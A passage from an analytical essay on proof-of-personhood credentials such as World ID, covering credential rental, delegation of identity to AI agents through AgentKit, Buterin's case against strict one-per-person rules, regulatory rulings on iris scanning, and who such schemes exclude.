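Re-authentication, a repeated check that the enrolled person still holds the credential, works well against theft and one-off sales because the new holder can't pass. It does much less against an operator who keeps paying the original person. A monthly 15-minute check would take three hours a year from every honest user and, at the Indonesian wage above, would cost an operator $2.16 per account over the same period.

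Idena's pools are also the clearest documented example of authentication farms, in which operators organise many people to pass such checks for accounts that those people don't control. Holding everyone's checks at the same time forces a farm to find nearly as many people as it has accounts, but it also excludes honest people who are asleep or at work.

A face check on the phone takes only seconds. World's white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, describes one that runs on the user's own device, though according to the paper neither the device's software nor its camera input is fully trustworthy. The person holding the phone may be the attacker, who can try to replace the camera's picture with an AI-generated video of the seller. More simply, the attacker can pay the seller to appear whenever a check is due. Frequent checks also make it more likely that honest users will be wrongly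 rejected. If a check wrongly fails 1% of the time, someone who takes it weekly has a 41% chance of at least one failure in a year.

Expiry limits how long a sold credential stays useful. Suppose 2% of holders sell each year. If credentials never expire, about 10% of those issued five years ago will have been sold. If they expire after one year, about 1% of those in use will have been sold, assuming sales are spread evenly over the year. But everyone then has to enrol again every year, including people who live far from the nearest Orb. Sellers also get a new credential each time they enrol, so they can be paid every year.

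Re-registration lets people return to the issuer, prove who they are and cancel their old ID. It requires no action from people who keep their credentials. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, discussed it in a 2023 essay on biometric proof of personhood. A buyer can never be sure of keeping an ID that the seller can cancel, and the seller could even sell the same ID several times. By March 2023, World had described a version in which a second Orb scan reclaims the ID, but it conceded to users that its precautions "do not entirely safeguard against collusion", as The Block reported.

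Buyers can respond to re-registration by paying in instalments for as long as the account keeps working, so that the seller earns more by not reclaiming the ID. Re-registration also works only if sellers know about it and live near an Orb. It creates a new risk for honest users too, because an attacker who could fool the Orb with a copy of someone's iris could take over that person's ID.

A reissued credential must also keep the person's old pseudonyms. If someone returns with a new secret number, the pseudonym computed from it will also be new, and a service where they already have an account will let them open another. An issuer can prevent this by keeping the underlying identity and changing only the keys that control it.

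World moved in this direction in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes an account no longer tied to the device used at enrolment, whose owner can replace its keys, recover it and use it on several devices. This helps anyone who loses a phone, but it might also make renting easier if an owner can keep the ID on one device while a customer uses it on another.

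BrightID users can recover an account on a new phone with help from contacts they have chosen, whereas World uses a second scan. A seller with cooperative friends could therefore take back a sold account. This method needs no special hardware, but it is little use to someone who has lost touch with their contacts. A careful buyer could also insist that the seller name the buyer's associates as recovery contacts before the sale.

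A service doesn't need the issuer's help to limit what each account can gain. If the shop replaces its $5 credit with $1 off each of a customer's first five orders, an operator has to keep an account working for longer to collect the same amount, but honest customers also wait longer for their money. The operator can still use the same credential at other services.

None of these measures stops an operator from employing a willing person indefinitely. Of these, I expect re-registration to give the most protection for the least trouble to honest users, if it is cheap and easy to access.

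### Lending a credential to an AI agent

Lending a verified account is sometimes harmless. For example, a person might want an AI agent to buy them a concert ticket from a shop that allows one per customer. In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their identity to agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*).

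The owner must first pass an Orb check and then register the agent's wallet, which holds a key the agent can sign with, in a public registry called AgentBook. Browserbase, a company that provides web browsers for agents, says registration happens once. When the agent visits a participating service, it signs a challenge, and the service looks up the wallet to find an anonymous ID for the owner.

According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, the search company gives each person 100 free searches a month, shared among all of that person's agents. World demonstrated the same idea by offering 500 hats, limited to one per verified person. Agents found the shop and placed the orders, but running extra agents didn't entitle anyone to a second hat, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*.

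AgentKit therefore deals well with one person who runs many agents, but it can't prevent many people from registering agents for one operator. If 1,000 people each register a wallet that the same operator controls, Exa will count 1,000 separate people and allow 100,000 free searches a month. The operator doesn't need their phones or World ID keys, so this is more convenient than renting an account in the usual way.

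Permitted delegation and rental produce the same signature but differ in the arrangement behind it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, drawing on work by Marc Stiegler, says proper sharing requires, among other things, that owners can share only part of their permissions, withdraw them later and make someone responsible for how they are used. A person who asks an agent to get one hat and can cut off its access afterwards has delegated. Many of Idena's workers, by contrast, had no control over their accounts and no say in what happened to the earnings.

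A service could let an agent make one purchase with the owner's permission, have that permission expire afterwards, and ask the owner to confirm anything more important in person. A poll might refuse agents altogether, since a vote is easy to sell and there is nothing to deliver to the voter.

A service that looks up a wallet can see its address and anonymous ID, but not who controls it or whether the owner took money for registering it. Because the ID comes from a shared registry, two services that look up the same wallet should get the same ID and be able to match their records, which a service-specific pseudonym would prevent.

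Services can also look for accounts that act together, as in the Idena study, but agents make such patterns harder to interpret. Thousands of honest customers may use agents from the same few companies, and those agents may all place orders the second tickets go on sale. The destination of the goods or money is better evidence. If 200 of the hats had gone to one address, the shop would have had good reason to investigate.

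## Choosing how strict to be: privacy, exclusion and power

A strict one-per-person rule makes each extra account harder to get, even if it can't stop operators from renting real people's accounts. But an issuer enforcing the rule has to collect more data and turn more people away, and it gains power over everyone who needs its credential. A service has to decide how much data collection, exclusion and issuer power its purpose justifies.

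### One credential, several, or no limit

Adler and colleagues compare three arrangements. If people can collect unlimited credentials, issuers need very little data because they only check that an applicant is human, but a banned user can return immediately with another credential. If a single issuer gives everyone one credential, the limit is as strict as possible, but people who distrust that issuer must use it anyway or stay out. Adler and colleagues prefer a middle option, in which several issuers each give a person at most one credential.

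If a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open at most five accounts. An operator who wants 5,000 accounts needs credentials from at least 1,000 people, compared with 5,000 people under a single issuer. Someone working alone still can't open that many accounts unless they can buy credentials.

Buying credentials probably gets easier as the number of issuers grows. Adler and colleagues point out that people have more to lose by selling their only credential, while someone with five can sell four and still have one to use. The limit on credentials per person also depends on every issuer checking applicants properly. If four issuers never make a mistake but a fifth enrols invented people for $1 each, an operator will use the fifth.

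Whether five accounts per person is tolerable depends on what the accounts can do. The shop with the $5 giveaway would lose at most $25 to any one customer. In a poll that stands at 520 to 480, if eleven people on the losing side each vote again from their four other accounts, they add 44 votes and reverse the result.

A service can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people. Adler and colleagues give the example of two states that each enrol only their own residents, so few people could get both credentials. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether another issuer has already accepted a person's card. Someone who picked one issuer to avoid another would be less happy with that check.

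### Buterin's case against a strict rule

In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that a strict limit of one ID per person is dangerous even when zero-knowledge proofs ("ZK") hide everyone's identity. He thinks the danger is much the same whether the scheme relies on iris scans or passports.

Buterin's first concern is pseudonymity. An average person can now run about five Google accounts, and might keep one under their real name and another for opinions they don't want their employer to read. If a social network allows only one account per person, they have to choose. The proof hides their name from the network but doesn't give them a second account. World ID can produce separate pseudonyms for separate actions within one app, but Buterin expects most apps to use one fixed ID per user because that suits their business.

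The second concern is coercion. All of a person's pseudonyms come from the secret number *s*, so a government or employer that forces them to reveal it can compute *H*(*s*, A), *H*(*s*, B) and so on, and find their account at every service. Buterin notes that the US already requires visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. One defence is to have the service take part in computing the pseudonym, so that users can't prove on their own which account is theirs. The service's operator then has to be online each time a pseudonym is computed, and anyone who can also coerce the operator can still identify the account.

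Someone with several credentials can reveal one to a coercer and hide the rest. Under a strict rule, the coercer knows there is only one to ask for. Buterin argues that a fixed allowance of five is hardly better, because the coercer will ask for all five. This objection applies to the middle course only if nearly everyone holds a credential from every issuer. If most people have one or two of the five, a coercer can't tell whether someone is holding one back.

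Errors are the third concern. An injury can change an iris and a stateless person has no passport, and a strict scheme gives these people no other way to qualify. A hostile government could also print millions of passports for people who don't exist.

Extra accounts protect people less than they used to, because AI can link accounts by word choice and posting times. About 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person among 8.6 billion. Buterin accepts this and concludes that people need a wide safety margin, so that one slip doesn't expose everything they do.

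### Why *N* identities should cost *N*²

Buterin doesn't want unlimited cheap accounts either. He thinks the $8 a month Twitter charged for its checkmark was too little to seriously limit abuse. Raising a flat price would shut out poor users long before it stopped a rich attacker.

His alternative starts from voting. If money buys votes, someone with ten times as much money as another person can buy ten times as many. They also have ten times as much at stake, so each vote is worth ten times as much to them, and their total benefit from voting is 100 times as large. Buterin generalises that if *N* identities give their holder *N*² units of power, they should cost *N*² units. A hundred identities would then cost 10,000 units, not 100.

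The *N*th identity costs *N*² − (*N* − 1)² = 2*N* − 1 units, so the first costs 1, the second 3 and the hundredth 199. Most people could afford a second identity for private use, while a farm would quickly run out of money. If a unit is $1, someone who claims the shop's $5 credit *N* times makes 5*N* − *N*² dollars. Their profit peaks at $6 with two or three accounts and falls to zero at five.

No scheme charges exactly this price. To charge 199 units for the hundredth identity, an issuer has to know that the same party holds the other 99, which a Sybil attack is designed to hide. An operator can also pay 100 people to get one identity each. Each person then pays the first-identity price of 1 unit, so the total falls to 100 units.

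Buterin thinks a mix of schemes comes close. Most people have some of the usual forms of identification, such as a phone number, a passport or a Google account, but not all. Each additional one takes more effort to get than the last, so the total effort rises even faster than *N*². This works only while no single scheme covers nearly everybody. Once one does, services can demand it alone, which restores the strict rule. World, with 18 million Orb users, is a long way from that point.

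Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, already combines many weak signals into one score to protect grant rounds, according to *Resilient plural identity* by IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group. But if operators can buy every signal in bulk, the thousandth identity costs them no more than the first, so the score needs to include at least some signals that are hard to get twice.

The best argument for strict uniqueness is equality. Under a mix, someone with two passports, a good phone and plenty of friends can cast more votes than someone with one document. Buterin himself counts the extra identities of dual citizens as a fault in passport schemes. World has mostly based its case on security. In its answers to Bavaria's data protection authority, it compared World ID to the biometric locks on secure buildings and said that protecting online services from fraud requires keeping iris codes for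 a long time.

The organiser of a binding vote should probably put equality first, and should accept one issuer or several whose members don't overlap. In a discussion forum, pseudonymity matters more and a second account does less harm.

### What the proof hides and what enrolment collects

Zero-knowledge proofs limit only what a service learns when someone signs up. To enrol people, proof-of-personhood schemes collect far more, such as pictures of a face and irises, the name on a passport or a record of who knows whom. Proof of Humanity also makes applicants' videos public.

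Issuers can limit the data they keep. Adler and colleagues suggest that an issuer checking identity cards could record that a card number has been used without recording which credential it led to. The issuer would also have to avoid storing anything that indirectly links the card to the credential, such as the exact time of issue. These measures wouldn't stop a service from tracking its users by other means, or from tricking them into uploading an identity card by calling the upload re-authentication.

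World's disputes with regulators are mainly about enrolment. BayLDA (2025), the Bavarian authority, made the most detailed case in a decision announced in December 2024. It reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It also ordered the foundation to erase the codes collected through its European subsidiary, obtain explicit consent for future comparisons, and let people have their data erased. The foundation would have to pay €50,000 per order if it missed the main deadlines.

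World replied that the codes weren't personal data, because it didn't link them to names and used them only to check that applicants were unique, not to identify them. It said it had voluntarily erased the codes in May 2024, when it began splitting each one among several parties. BayLDA hadn't yet been able to verify the erasure, so it ordered World to erase both the codes and the pieces.

Splitting the codes makes theft harder. But World's contracts against recombining the pieces bound only the foundation's own subsidiary and Tools for Humanity, which is weak protection against World itself. World's claim that it doesn't identify anyone is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the code, which is to recognise the same person if they come back.

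Erasure orders conflict with a one-per-person rule more directly than other orders do. Once an issuer erases someone's code, that person can enrol again as a newcomer, and a forum that banned them won't recognise them. If the issuer also cancels the old credential, the person has only one working credential but can still get around the ban. World told BayLDA that it already accepted erasure requests, that this made the system significantly less useful, and that going further could defeat the system's purpose. If regulators accepted the delay, an issuer could wait six months before erasing a code, which would limit each person to re-enrolling twice a year.

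World appealed against the Bavarian decision and said it concerned outdated practices, as BeInCrypto reported. The deadlines start only when the decision becomes definitive.

Spain acted earlier, in March 2024, when its data protection agency, the AEPD, suspended World's scanning there. Its *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional* cited large-scale processing of personal data, especially that of minors. The national court, the Audiencia Nacional (2024), refused an urgent request to lift the suspension, giving more weight to the public's interest in data protection than to the company's mainly economic interest.

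In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the AEPD that it would relaunch in Barcelona the following month. It said that users now kept their own biometric data and that a new form of split computation anonymised everything leaving the Orb. The agency responded with a formal warning, AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026). It thought the iris code still looked like biometric data, and that users didn't fully control data they could reach only through the company's app. It also found that the company's impact assessments hadn't established that the scanning was necessary and proportionate, including whether a method without biometrics would do. The warning concerned possible breaches and imposed no fine. The relaunch didn't go ahead as planned, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

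### Paying people for their scans

Thousands of people queued at a Nairobi conference centre in 2023 after World promised them 7,000 shillings (about $50), according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*. The government stopped the biometric scanning within days. Amnesty International Kenya's *Statement on the High Court Ruling Declaring Worldcoin’s Operations Illegal in Kenya* (2025) calls the campaign predatory and says it targeted vulnerable communities with a promise of financial inclusion.

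The High Court of Kenya ruled against World on 5 May 2025, in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The judge found that World had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment and that consent given in exchange for cryptocurrency was invalid, as allAfrica reported. She banned World from collecting more data and gave it seven days to delete what it had, under the Data Protection Commissioner's supervision, according to the law firm Michalsons. The Katiba Institute, which brought the case, has since welcomed the deletion.

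Other regulators have objected to payment. Brazil's data protection authority barred World from paying for iris scans in January 2025, arguing that money could distort people's consent. In November 2025, Thai regulators ordered World to stop its scans and delete the data of about 1.2 million people.

World answered in Bavaria that taking part is voluntary. Buterin gives a better defence of the payments, which is that a small handout lets people without cryptocurrency make their first transactions and purchases online. That is a reason to give people money, but not to require an iris scan in return. For the Spanish relaunch, Tools for Humanity planned to offer subscriptions and benefits at local businesses instead of tokens. This might ease the objection, though a free subscription can still sway someone who is short of money.

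Services have their own reason to object to paying people to enrol. Somebody who enrols only for $50 has no use for the credential afterwards and will probably sell it cheaply. A scheme that pays for scans may therefore recruit the people most likely to supply the rental market.

### Who gets left out

Each kind of check excludes different people. Passport and identity card checks exclude the about 850 million people who, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, have no official identity document. Refugees may also struggle to replace lost papers. People who live far from an Orb can't readily use one, and an eye injury or disease can make an iris unreadable. BrightID is difficult to use for people who have few contacts or whose contacts don't use it. Nearly all the schemes rely on users having a fairly good smartphone, and repeated checks are especially tiresome for older people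 who aren't comfortable with technology.

Accepting a second kind of check as an alternative helps a lot if it excludes different people. If each check excludes 10% of customers and the failures are unrelated, only 1% fail both. In practice the figure will be higher, because people without a passport are also more likely to lack a smartphone. A service can stay open to people who fail both by asking for proof only for extras. A shop, for example, can sell to everybody and limit the $5 credit to people with a credential.

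In *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*, Ide and Sharma (2025) studied what users want. In October 2024 they interviewed 23 adults, ten in the US and most of the others in Europe, for about 90 minutes each. Participants watched a video explaining personhood credentials, discussed using them in six settings, such as banking, healthcare and social media, and then sketched their own designs.

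A government document was the most popular basis for a credential in every setting except social media and AI chatbots. For chatbots, participants preferred a phone number, with an iris scan second. A phone number is also about the weakest choice, because phone verifications sell so cheaply. One participant said she would stay with email or traditional checks because she knew what data they kept. She also said travelling to an Orb wasn't practical. Others worried about how much power a small group of issuers would have. Several of the participants' design ideas, including regular biometric checks and credentials that expire, would also make credentials harder to rent.

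The study can identify concerns, but 23 participants are too few to measure how common those concerns are. The participants were also unusually well placed to use these schemes: 87% had a degree, 65% had a background in technology, and all had used services that asked them to verify themselves. If people like these hesitate over an Orb, the general public may hesitate more. The study offers little evidence about people without identity documents or a phone.

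### Issuers and services with too much power

An issuer that can refuse or revoke a credential can shut someone out of every service that requires it. A government could use this power against dissidents, or keep its critics from enrolling with a private issuer by blocking the issuer's hardware at the border. An issuer could create false credentials for its own use. Adler and colleagues also warn about schemes tied to a cryptocurrency, such as World's, because the issuer has a financial interest that its users may not share.

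They propose independent audits, open-source software, storing as little data as possible, and a right to leave a scheme and be forgotten. They also suggest that governments and other organisations could run an issuer jointly, in a similar way to ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. Audits and open code help people detect misuse, but they don't get a wrongly refused person back online. A second issuer does, which may be the strongest practical argument for accepting more than one issuer.

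Credentials also give services more power, because a banned user can't return with a new account. Such a ban is useful against a scammer but harsh on someone who broke a rule by accident, so Adler and colleagues want services to make their rules easy to find and understand beforehand. Services that enforce bans this way should also let users appeal.

Once credentials are common, some services will demand one without needing it. A news site doesn't need to verify that each reader is a different person, but it might ask for a credential anyway to keep out AI agents or to count its audience for advertisers. Issuers could require services to apply for access first, as India does for private companies that want to use Aadhaar. That might prevent some needless demands, but it would also let the issuer decide which services can use the credential.
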